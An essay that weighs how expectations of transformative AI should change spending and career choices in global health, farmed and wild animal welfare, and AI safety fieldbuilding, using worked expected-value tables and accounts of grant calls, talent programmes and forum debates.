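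The value of a programme that pays off over 30 years depends on when AI reaches the problem the programme works on, which may be long after AGI exists. The table shows how many of the 30 units remain under different assumptions.

| AI cancels the remaining benefits | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 21.6 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| After 5 years | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| After 10 years | 24 | 18 | 12 |
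| After 20 years | 27 | 24 | 21 |

Someone who accepts Hassabis's forecast and expects society to change almost at once belongs near the top of the table, though the programme loses most of its value only if that person is also fairly confident. Someone who accepts the same forecast but agrees with Kapoor and colleagues about institutions belongs near the bottom, where the programme keeps at least 70% of its value. How fast AI spreads can therefore matter more than whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2031. At a 90% chance, moving the date from two years away to five preserves only 2.7 more units, while moving it from five years to 20 preserves another 13.5.

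Slow institutions offer less protection against catastrophe. A new malaria drug has to get through trials, factories and clinics before it can replace bed nets, but an AI takeover would not need anyone's approval. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, unless something quite unforeseeable happened. He was wrong about nuclear weapons, but not because a nuclear war would have spread slowly. A person can reasonably expect abundance to arrive slowly and still fear a catastrophe within a few years. If that person puts the chance of extinction in three years at 50% and expects AI to have no other effect on the 30-year programme, the programme is worth 16.5 units, almost the same as in the original example.

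## Global health and animal welfare programmes rethought for transformative AI

Someone who expects transformative AI and still wants to fight malaria or factory farming has three options. They can get results before AI changes much, try to make the change go better for poor people or animals, or save money and keep staff flexible until it is clearer what will help. The table sorts the main proposals in both fields. Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells without slaughtering an animal.

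| | Global health and development | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off before the change | Mosquito nets, vaccines, AI tools for today's clinics | Stunners for shrimp farms, welfare reforms that take effect within a few years |
| Shapes the change | Capacity to test and approve new drugs, taxes that don't depend on wages, plans for sharing AI wealth | Preventing bans on cultivated meat, influencing how AI systems treat animals, opposing laws that would preserve factory farms |
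| Waits | Savings for later giving | Financial reserves, adaptable staff, research on what to do |

### Coefficient Giving's call for health projects

In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work that would prepare global health and development for transformative AI. It expected to spend $10–30 million and took applications until 21 August. Coefficient Giving wrote in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth doesn't focus on transformative AI, and that the call was a step towards filling this gap.

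One of its scenarios is a "compressed 21st century" in medicine, in which AI achieves decades of biological progress in a few years. If trials, approval and distribution don't keep pace, cures could exist long before they reach people in poor countries. A country that waits for the new drugs before it starts building trial sites and training regulators will be several years late.

AI might produce enough wealth to end global poverty without anyone having a way to distribute it or the political support to do so. Alternatively, it might make poor countries poorer. Many of them hope to grow by exporting manufactured goods or by selling services such as call centres and software. If companies use robots to move factories back to rich countries and AI to do the remote work, poor countries would lose both options. Countries in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would have large numbers of young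 people without jobs, governments would collect less tax on wages, and health systems would lose funding.

The funder gave examples of what it might support at different sizes:

- for under $100,000, a map of which jobs in poor countries are exposed to AI, or a study of which stages of drug development would become the bottleneck;
- for $100,000 to $1 million, 12–18 months of research on how governments could raise money as wages shrink, or a quarterly survey of incomes in outsourcing, transcription and content moderation;
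- for $1–10 million, a new organisation to plan access to drugs that AI discovers, or a team inside a government to redesign its cash transfers.

It also suggested studying how charities' cost-effectiveness estimates should change, including the weight they give to health compared with income. Under Nardo's model, the estimates would probably give health more weight, because abundance would make saving a life more valuable and a small rise in income almost worthless.

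Coefficient Giving doesn't claim to know which scenario is most likely, and planned to fund projects suited to different ones. It preferred supporting new people and organisations, who can change course, to funding academic papers specified in advance. Its grants would usually last no more than two years. Some of the projects look useful even if AI has less impact than expected, because poor countries need better drug regulators and tax systems anyway. A design for a global institution to share the benefits of AI would be of little use in that case.

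### Comparison with nets, vaccines and AI tools

Established programmes do not depend on a theory of how AI will develop. A vaccine usually protects a child within weeks, and a bed net works from the first night. Coefficient Giving's ordinary health grants can also show results quickly. In 2025, a diagnostics company it supports reached a total of 3 million sickle cell tests distributed in 40 countries. The new call is small compared with this kind of work. Even $30 million is about a seventh of what Coefficient Giving gave in August for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

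GiveWell expects those nets to prevent a death for every $4,100, so $5 million would prevent about 1,220 deaths. Suppose an organisation that prepares regulators costs the same, and has a 10% chance of bringing a new malaria treatment into use one month sooner. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so a treatment that halved this would save 25,000 lives in a month. If AI produces such a treatment, the organisation would save an expected 2,500 lives. It would therefore save more lives than the nets, in expectation, if the chance of AI producing the treatment is above about 49%.

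The invented 10% is the weakest number here. GiveWell can draw on trials of bed nets, but nobody has measured how much sooner a drug arrives if regulators are trained before it exists. That is a good reason to spend far more on nets for now, but also to make some small grants for such training, since a country that has prepared for one new drug can show whether preparation helps.

The call excludes most projects that use AI as a tool for health or education, although the funder supports some of these through its regular grants and may hold a separate call for them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier call from the research programme Grand Challenges, asked for such projects. It invited people in poorer countries to find safe uses for large language models such as ChatGPT-4, and wanted local people to lead and own the work so that the tools would suit the communities that used them.

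A chatbot that helps a nurse recognise pneumonia can help patients this year, as a bed net can. The model behind it will soon be out of date, but the clinic can switch to a better one and keep its patient records and trained staff. Such a tool does little about a collapse in tax revenue, which explains why the funder kept the two kinds of work apart. The two still overlap. One of the funder's own examples is an organisation that would use AI, mobile payments and satellite data to run randomised trials more cheaply.

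### How long will a cage-free pledge last?

Animal advocates often campaign for pledges from food companies, which can take years to carry out and are supposed to last for decades. In 2025 the advocacy group Anima International asked for advice on how transformative AI should change such work. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West spent about three days on the question and wrote *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*. Both mostly think about AI rather than animals, and they expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. They advised advocates to count only the good a pledge does before AI transforms the world, unless someone can explain why the pledge would survive that change.

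An analysis of Anima's work in Poland had estimated that its corporate commitments had a median useful life of 37 years. A rough adjustment for AI reduced that to nine years. If commitments lapse at a constant rate and help the same number of hens each year, this shorter life reduces their expected value by about three-quarters. Vaintrob and West also suggested a cruder rule of ignoring all benefits more than ten years away.

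Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, objected in the comments by describing six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them, a cage-free pledge by McDonald's no longer matters, because there are no physical humans, people eat entirely different food, or nobody wants McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives a radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. Bollard thought the last three were too likely to ignore.

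West replied that companies already feel justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rise by about 40%, and that a McDonald's run by robots would have a stronger justification. He also expected that more profitable alternatives to battery cages would soon emerge in such a world. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, gave a 65% chance that physical humans will be gone, 15% that food will be completely different and 15% that there will be no AGI, which leaves 5% for any other outcome.

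Even on Dickens's numbers, the pledge matters in roughly one future in seven. West is right that advocates should have to argue that a pledge will survive instead of assuming it. But a discount of about 85% seems easier to defend than one of 100%, and Dickens agreed that near-term animal work should not be discounted to zero.

Fast programmes lose much less. The Shrimp Welfare Project supplies farms with stunners, so that shrimp are unconscious when they die. Vasco Grilo estimated in the same discussion that a stunner comes into use about 1.6 years after a donation and then helps for ten years. A donor who counts only the first ten years after the gift would include 84% of the benefit, and one who counts only the first five would include 34%. For a corporate campaign that took four years to work and then helped for ten, the shares would be 60% and 10%. If the two were equally good without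 AI, the stunner would be 1.4 times as good with the ten-year limit and 3.4 times as good with the five-year one.

*Transformative AI is not a decisive argument* (2026) reports that several donors and advocates, including its author, have moved towards work with faster results for this reason. The essay accepts much of the case for doing so. Wild Animal Initiative's research on how to help wild animals, for example, needs at least 15 years to produce benefits, and depends on continued funding, stable politics and human influence over nature, among other things, throughout that time. If five such conditions each had a 97% chance of holding each year, all five would hold for 15 years only about 10% of the time. The essay still warns against dropping slow work completely.

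The essay suggests that a slow programme should still be chosen over a fast one if it would do more than five times as much good. But a slow programme with a 10% chance of surviving would have to do ten times as much. The essay's better argument is that if all large funders leave wild animal welfare, the field may close, and reopening it would be expensive if AI turned out to develop slowly.

### Will AI replace meat from animals?

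Many people expect AI to end factory farming by making cultivated meat cheap. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) tested part of this idea by examining what AI could do within five years about each of nine obstacles to the industry, assuming transformative AI does not arrive in that time.

They concluded that AI could help with three of them: designing cells and the liquid that feeds them, making the science work in larger tanks, and matching the taste and texture of meat. For instance, a company that can afford only 100 of 1,000 possible experiments could use AI to pick the most informative ones. AI could partly help with making production profitable and getting regulators' approval. The outlook for the remaining four (equipment costs, political bans, consumers' attitudes and investment) was unclear or poor. Companies also keep their data secret, which leaves little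 to train AI models on, and conventional meat producers can use the same tools with more data and money.

Rethink Priorities, which published the report, therefore recommends preventing further bans on cultivated meat, funding open data and measuring whether people who buy it eat less conventional meat. If AI solves the technical problems, progress will depend mainly on political work.

*TAI driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) is more optimistic about the research, because the cells divide every 20–70 hours and automated laboratories could run many experiments in parallel. It also notes that regulators mostly restrict sales rather than research. *The future will be weirder than that* rejects the political forecast altogether, arguing that there is no obvious reason the politics of 2026 would still matter after AGI. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Rethink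 Priorities report covers the next five years without transformative AI. A ban passed in that period could delay cultivated meat even if a superintelligence later made the ban irrelevant.

Cheap cultivated meat might not end factory farming. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* gives an 80% chance that AI makes cheap cultivated meat possible and a 40% chance that it then supplies most meat, for a combined 32%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the second figure at 70%, which would give 56%. The lower estimate rests on the idea that AI will make animal farming cheaper too. If a year's supply of one kind of meat costs $10 and the other costs $10.25, a rich person will choose whichever they prefer, and only 13% of consumers currently prefer cultivated meat.

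That forecast assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. A commenter who works on AI safety thought this was the wrong future to plan for, arguing that a company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat chicken, instead of making the planet habitable for people. Another commenter observed that effective altruists outside animal welfare tend to be almost certain that AI will end factory farming, while most of those who work on animal welfare consider the risk of it continuing unacceptably high. This commenter suspected that animal advocates want to believe their work still matters, but also that the others are overconfident about a strange future. Given this disagreement, the 32% is mostly useful for showing how much the forecast depends on what people will want to eat.

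### Automated farms, AI values and lasting laws

AI is already changing animal farming. In precision livestock farming, cameras and sensors monitor animals and software adjusts their feed or surroundings. This could help a farmer notice a sick pig sooner, or help a company keep more animals with fewer workers. Plant Based News' *AI Caught In ‘Tug-Of-War’ Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* mentions Atarraya, which makes AI-powered shrimp farms, and Meyn, which uses AI to automate chicken slaughter. It also reports that Bollard doubts an industry unwilling to pay for air conditioning or fire sprinklers will buy sensors for the animals' benefit.

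A contributor to *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* who works at the Shrimp Welfare Project hopes to use underwater cameras and smart feeders to improve shrimp welfare. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* (2026) found evidence for and against this hope, but concluded that most adoption of such technology is driven by productivity. Extreme wealth might eventually make decent treatment so cheap that regulators could require it everywhere. But farms already neglect many improvements that cost very little, so low cost alone probably won't be enough.

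Other advocates want to influence AI systems directly. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* describes a hypothetical AGI that treats animal protein as the best kind and replaces cows with fish because they are more efficient. To prevent such outcomes, some groups create training data sympathetic to animals, and others build tests that measure how models treat animals. The mapping project gave Anthropic four out of ten for alignment with animal welfare, compared with two for its main competitors, because the document that guides its Claude models mentions animals. An AI research tool assigned most of the scores, so they are rough.

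This work may not last or even help. Developers may train future systems in completely different ways, and competition may matter more than any system's values, just as it makes humane farms hard to run today. Well-meant values can also do harm. West gave the example of a declaration that all beings have a right to their natural genetic structure. An AI that enforced it would stop people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain.

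Laws could preserve present practices in a similar way. According to Vaintrob and West, the US government already buys surplus farm products, and these purchases could keep animal farms profitable even if nobody wanted the meat. They compared this with dock workers whose contracts still pay them after machines have taken over their jobs. They considered preventing such lock-in the most promising subject for further research, but found no project ready for funding.

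### What advocates have started, stopped and reordered

Most of the work animal advocates have started is preparation. *Request for proposals for AI x animals* (2026) announced a shared fund to teach advocates to use AI, build connections between groups and pay for practical research. The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute had contributed. The organisers thought they could spend about $500,000 well and were still seeking up to $200,000. Coefficient Giving's health call was at least 20 times as large. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing Our Latest Movement Grants Disbursement* lists $35,198 for a Rethink Priorities study of how AI may affect farmed animals, particularly fish and shrimp, in Latin America and Asia.

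Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* had players test advocacy strategies against imagined futures. *Input needed* asked the movement for strategies, with a plan to turn the best into pilot programmes by mid-2026. The Shrimp Welfare Project is encouraging its staff to make AI part of their normal work.

There is much less evidence that anyone has stopped existing work. Vaintrob and West advised against campaigns to restrict precision farming, because new regulations would take years to help, and against building a mass movement around AI and animals. Yet conventional campaigns continue, and in 2025 groups that Coefficient Giving supports won improvements for hundreds of millions of chickens in Europe. *Transformative AI is not a decisive argument* says that most funders still aren't trying hard to get results quickly.

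Some individuals have changed their plans more than their organisations have. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) describes moving from work on farmed animals to AI safety, AI welfare and building effective altruism. Harris considers faster results a reasonable goal but the least promising of the available changes, because it makes the abolition of factory farming before transformative AI less likely. Harris suggests animal groups could instead campaign for public acceptance of cultivated meat, or help make it compatible with religious dietary rules.

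A commenter on Vaintrob and West's review argued that a donor who cares about animals and expects AGI within ten years should invest now and give later, when it is clearer what works. But advocates would still need time after AGI arrives to find out what works, and animals would suffer in the meantime. *The animal welfare movement could scale fast* (2026) advises groups that expect more money to favour choices they can reverse, such as pilots and fixed-term contracts. These let groups spend some of the money and still change course later.

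### Is this AI work under another name?

Planning for transformative AI could turn health and animal welfare into branches of AI policy, which Coefficient Giving tried to prevent in its health call. It left catastrophic risks to its separate AI fund and said that the central questions were still who benefits, by how much, at what cost, and compared with what alternative. By that standard, a tax reform that keeps clinics open when wages fall is a health project, even though AI is the reason for it.

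The label still matters, because Coefficient Giving divides its budget by worldview. A weak AI policy proposal might lose to better ones in the AI budget and then get money meant for the poor. Comparing each proposal with bed nets would guard against this. But Mousa, the programme officer who posted the call on the EA Forum, told applicants they didn't need to quantify their impact, so the comparison depends on the funder's staff.

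For animals, the objection is partly right. Harris recommends that some advocates give up their specific focus on animals and work on making AI go well for all sentient life, which is an AI cause. Advocates who keep the focus have to show that their projects help animals more than ordinary AI safety work would. Whether they do depends on a claim that effective altruists debated in March 2026 during the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*: "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals."

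Suppose an AI safety project raises the chance of a good outcome for humans by one percentage point. If 70% of those outcomes are also good for animals, and no outcome that is bad for humans is good for animals, the project raises the chance of a good outcome for animals by 0.7 points. A specialised animal project of the same cost would have to raise it by more than 0.7 points to do better, or by more than 0.3 points if only 30% of good outcomes for humans are also good for animals. The threshold is lower still for someone who thinks that human extinction would at least end factory farming, because some of the outcomes that AI safety work prevents would then be better for farmed animals than the present.

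## Where AI safety careers stand between the two views

A foundation that can't decide between malaria nets and AI safety can fund both, but a person's working hours are harder to split. Suppose an expert needs ten hours a week to keep up with a field, which leaves 30 hours of a 40-hour week for useful work. Someone who works in two fields needs 20 hours to keep up and has 20 left, a third less than the specialist. People can spread their effort in other ways, such as changing fields after ten years or working on malaria and donating to AI safety. But at any one time they usually have to pick one job, however unsure they are about the causes.

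### Choosing neutrally and then working on one cause

Ryan Kidd started in climate activism, moved on to modelling nuclear winter, and settled on AI after reading Ord's *The Precipice*. A student effective altruism group in Queensland had taught him how to compare causes. He now runs MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. His account is one of several in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Bergal helps Coefficient Giving bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. Kidd works only on AI, but he got there in a cause-neutral way, by changing causes when the arguments changed.

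Other people never made that comparison, as far as their accounts show. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that making it go well was important. He didn't know anyone was working on this until he met the AI safety community at Harvard. Alexandra Souly, then a software engineer at Microsoft, took a BlueDot course and became convinced that AI safety was urgent. She now tests AI models at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. People like Nadeau and Souly can do the same jobs as Kidd without holding any view about cause neutrality. They still depend on effective altruism's money, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and paid for Souly's master's degree.

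The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involve AI, but that some people trying to maximise their impact should still work on something else, depending on their situation and abilities.

### How people got into the field

The number of people working full-time on reducing AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which attributes much of the growth to active recruiting. The early field was closely tied to the effective altruism and rationality communities. Every researcher interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* knew about at least one of them, and most were active in at least one.

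In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

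More people cited Yudkowsky as an influence than any other writer, but almost twice as many cited 80,000 Hours, which covered many causes at the time. Fourteen people cited Singer, who is best known for writing about poverty and animals. Many people who now work on AI safety therefore seem to have come from a movement with several causes.

The figures probably make the programmes that Bergal's team funds look better than they are, because the team ran the survey and found some respondents through those programmes. The survey also left out people who heard the same arguments and did something else, and it mostly reflects 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks people now more often encounter AI safety without going through effective altruism first.

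Kairos supports student groups and runs workshops and a research programme called SPAR. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said that events such as the Hugging Face incident had sparked their interest. The number of strong applications has grown more slowly than the total.

### What the training programmes can show

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working to make AI more capable. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, about 36% of alumni would still be in it, compared with 78% of respondents. In 2026 MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded an organisation or research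 team.

These figures don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programmes for a living and is new to AI safety, argued that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way in.

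Thomas-Walters suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, 18 months after the decision. Public profiles would supply most of the data. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and that 78% of surveyed alumni thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Another reader objected that the comparison would miss the few best participants, who may do most of the good. Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety lab Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS. If he is right, he is a counterexample. The comparison is still worth making, because it would take few resources and would at least show whether the programmes help people near the cut-off.

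Whether the second condition holds depends on the kind of job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, perhaps twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025, so junior research jobs should have strong runners-up. Experienced grantmakers are much scarcer. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving will probably move more than $30 million in their first year.

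### A malaria epidemiologist considers an AI policy post

Suppose a think tank offers an AI policy job to an epidemiologist who has worked on malaria for 12 years. All the numbers here are invented. In the malaria job, the epidemiologist does 10 points of good a year and a successor would do 8, so staying adds 2 points a year. In the AI job, the epidemiologist would do 4 points in the first year, while learning, and 9 points in each later year. An AI point may be worth more or less than a malaria point, and the two communities disagree about that ratio.

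If the runner-up for the AI post would do 8 points every year, AI policy gets 4 fewer points from the move in the first year and one more in each later year, so the move breaks even at the end of the fifth year. Over ten years the move adds 5 AI points, while staying adds 20 malaria points, so the move is better only if an AI point is worth more than 4 malaria points. If nobody else would take the AI post, the move adds 85 AI points, and it is better even if an AI point is worth only a quarter of a malaria point.

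The number of years that count depends on when transformative AI arrives. For simplicity, the table assumes that work in either job stops mattering then. It shows how many malaria points an AI point must be worth for the move to be better.

| Years that count | Runner-up does 8 points a year | Runner-up does 6 points a year | Nobody takes the AI post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No ratio is enough | 1.5 | 0.27 |
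| 5 | No ratio is enough | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Whether the epidemiologist should take the AI policy job depends on who would fill it otherwise. If the post would stay empty, the timeline hardly matters. If the runner-up is strong and only three years count, the epidemiologist makes AI policy worse by taking the job, and a higher ratio increases the harm.

Personal fit also affects the required ratio. If the epidemiologist could do 12 points a year after training instead of 9, the required ratio over ten years with a strong runner-up would fall from 4 to about 0.6. At 7 points a year, no ratio would be enough. The ratio also depends on whether someone would replace the epidemiologist in the malaria job. If nobody would, staying is worth 100 points over ten years and the required ratio rises from 4 to 20.

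The risk that AI stalls has a modest effect on the required ratio. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI stalls after three years, the AI work proves worthless, and the epidemiologist returns to malaria slightly out of practice, at 9 points a year. The required ratio then rises from 4 to about 4.7. If the epidemiologist had forgotten so much that returning added nothing, the ratio would rise to 5.

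The example leaves out what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up takes another AI job that would otherwise have stayed empty, AI policy loses much less from the epidemiologist's move. An employer can say who came second, but probably not where that person will go.

Choosing a different AI job may help more than refining these numbers. An epidemiologist already knows how diseases spread, so a job on AI and pandemics would require less training. Bryce Cai, another of Coefficient Giving's grant recipients, had co-founded a company that made biology software easier to use. He planned to retrain in technical AI safety, but took an internship at SecureBio, where he tested how well AI agents could design proteins. He then took a full-time job there. If the epidemiologist could do 9 points from the first year on, the required ratio with a strong runner-up would be 2 over either three years or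 ten.

### Two advisers

If a pluralist adviser valued an AI point at 2 malaria points and a single-cause adviser valued it at 400, they would disagree about only one of the table's nine cells, the one with a ratio of 4. Both would recommend the move in six of the other cells and tell the epidemiologist to turn the post down in the remaining two.

They would differ more about what to do after turning it down. The single-cause adviser would suggest looking for another AI job, perhaps in grantmaking, and would pay little attention to who takes over the malaria work. The pluralist would probably suggest staying in malaria and giving some money to AI safety, or taking three months' leave to try AI work. The pluralist would also ask whether the malaria job would stay empty. If it would, an AI point would have to be worth more than 1.2 malaria points for the move to be worthwhile, even if nobody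 else wanted the AI post.

Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagreed about whether people in other fields should move to AI work. One had met dozens of people who felt pressured to work on AI regardless of their experience, and couldn't see why someone with a background in public health should switch. Another replied that two doctors from public health were now doing exceptional work on AI risk, and that in an emergency many people should drop what they are doing. The doctors' example shows that such a move can succeed, but not how often it does or who would have done the AI work otherwise.

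### Why Lightcone closed its offices

People with either view often use the same student groups, conferences and workplaces. In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley for effective altruists, rationalists and others working on existential risk. About 500 to 600 people used them. Rent, food, contractors and staff time cost roughly $1.4 million a year. In January 2023 Lightcone told members that it would close the offices in March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) later explained why.

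Habryka had thought the offices were valuable because the people in them were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse strengthened his doubts. He suspected that some alignment research had drawn investment into AI, and that people worried about AI risk had helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought effective altruists' aggressive recruiting had displaced much of the rationality community in the Bay Area. He thought his own work might also have done harm, and admitted that part of his unease might be ordinary alienation as his surroundings became more professional.

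Ben Pace thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice people more than they wanted to do what was right. Pace had spent a year admitting people largely for their good standing in the movement, and now wanted "a far more discerning boundary". Pace also had practical reasons, since running two sites took up staff time and few new projects had come out of people meeting at the offices.

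Most of the complaints concerned people who already worked on AI risk or said they did, and the offices were not closed to stop helping malaria charities. Habryka thought some of the work on AI risk might be making the danger worse, so people who agreed that AI comes first could still disagree about whom to support.

Pace had listed the Centre for Effective Altruism and MacAskill among projects that fell short. One critic replied that both had helped with work that clearly succeeded, including malaria nets and farm animal campaigns. The critic added that if worrying about AI had sped up its development, rationalists deserved much of the blame. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames only effective altruists, but Habryka had blamed both communities. Another reader asked what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023.

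Bergal argues more broadly that people who blame the AI companies on recruiting should also credit it with the movement that warns about AI, without which Bergal thinks the world would face the same risks more blindly. Habryka now agrees that the benefits may outweigh the harm. But he thinks recruiting is predictably very good when it puts people where they are rewarded for helping others understand the situation, and very bad when it puts them where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI. By MATS's count, eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable, but that is reassuring only if the jobs it counts as safety are the kind Habryka thinks are good.

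Lightcone still runs a shared space, Lighthaven, which mostly charges its users and hosts events, including large ones for neighbouring communities. Only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with the 100 or more who had regular access to Lightcone's earlier offices. Lightcone's staff think that charging people makes their relationship with the organisation less sycophantic. Charging also lets Lightcone host a conference without paying for its organisers' projects.

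### Who pays for career changes

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. It supports groups that work only on AI, such as MATS, but also the Centre for Effective Altruism, which still introduces people to several causes. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million to cover two years.

A separate Coefficient Giving fund supports donations and careers across causes. It made more than $30 million in grants between 2022 and March 2026, and has nearly three times as much money this year as in earlier years (Coefficient Giving, *Going Bigger*, 2026). In August it awarded $13.1 million to 28 careers organisations (Coefficient Giving, *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026). Thirteen of these are cause-neutral, and most of the rest concentrate on global health, including one that places Johns Hopkins graduate students in internships at vaccine organisations.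 The Kairos grant is nearly four times as large as all 28 grants combined.

The fund had estimated only a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, but it received 474. Many of the strongest came from organisations outside effective altruism. This should reassure people who worry that careers programmes for other causes take talent away from AI, because a student who wants to work on vaccines was probably never going to become an alignment researcher.

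The fund estimates that most of these grants will create about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, but calls the estimate early and uncertain. Like the AI programmes, it has to guess what people would have done without help. It also lists the relative value of different career changes as an open question, so it can't give the epidemiologist a settled figure for how they compare.

Coefficient Giving also funds individuals who want to reduce catastrophic risks or improve the long-term future, paying for degrees, unpaid internships and months of exploration. The epidemiologist could apply for a grant to move from malaria to AI policy, but an AI researcher could not use the same programme to make the opposite move.

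### Talent spread thin and people who can't go back

People who put AI first worry that talented people are spread too thinly. Bergal argues that bringing one equally talented friend into the field for life roughly doubles a person's impact, and that many recent hires at AI safety organisations could do more good by starting groups that recruit and train others. On this view, when a talented person stays in global health, AI safety loses both that person and everyone they might have recruited. But recruiting a friend has this effect only if the friend meets Thomas-Walters's two conditions.

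Those who favour several causes worry more about people who can't change course. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. Shorter training makes a career change more attractive when timelines are short, but this estimate covers only the top participants, roughly the best tenth in SPAR's case. One of Bergal's readers expected that about half of those who start in AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risk rather than research.

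The epidemiologist could probably return to public health, but a 20-year-old who leaves university for AI safety has much less to fall back on. Another reader proposed a stipend for people who try to start a recruiting or training project, fail and can't find a decent job. It would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years, or at most $300,000 per person. The reader expected most people to find work within months. If one in five claimed $5,000 a month for six months, the cost would average $6,000 per person who tried. That is cheap compared with what funders already spend on training, though the stipend would replace only lost income, not an unfinished degree.
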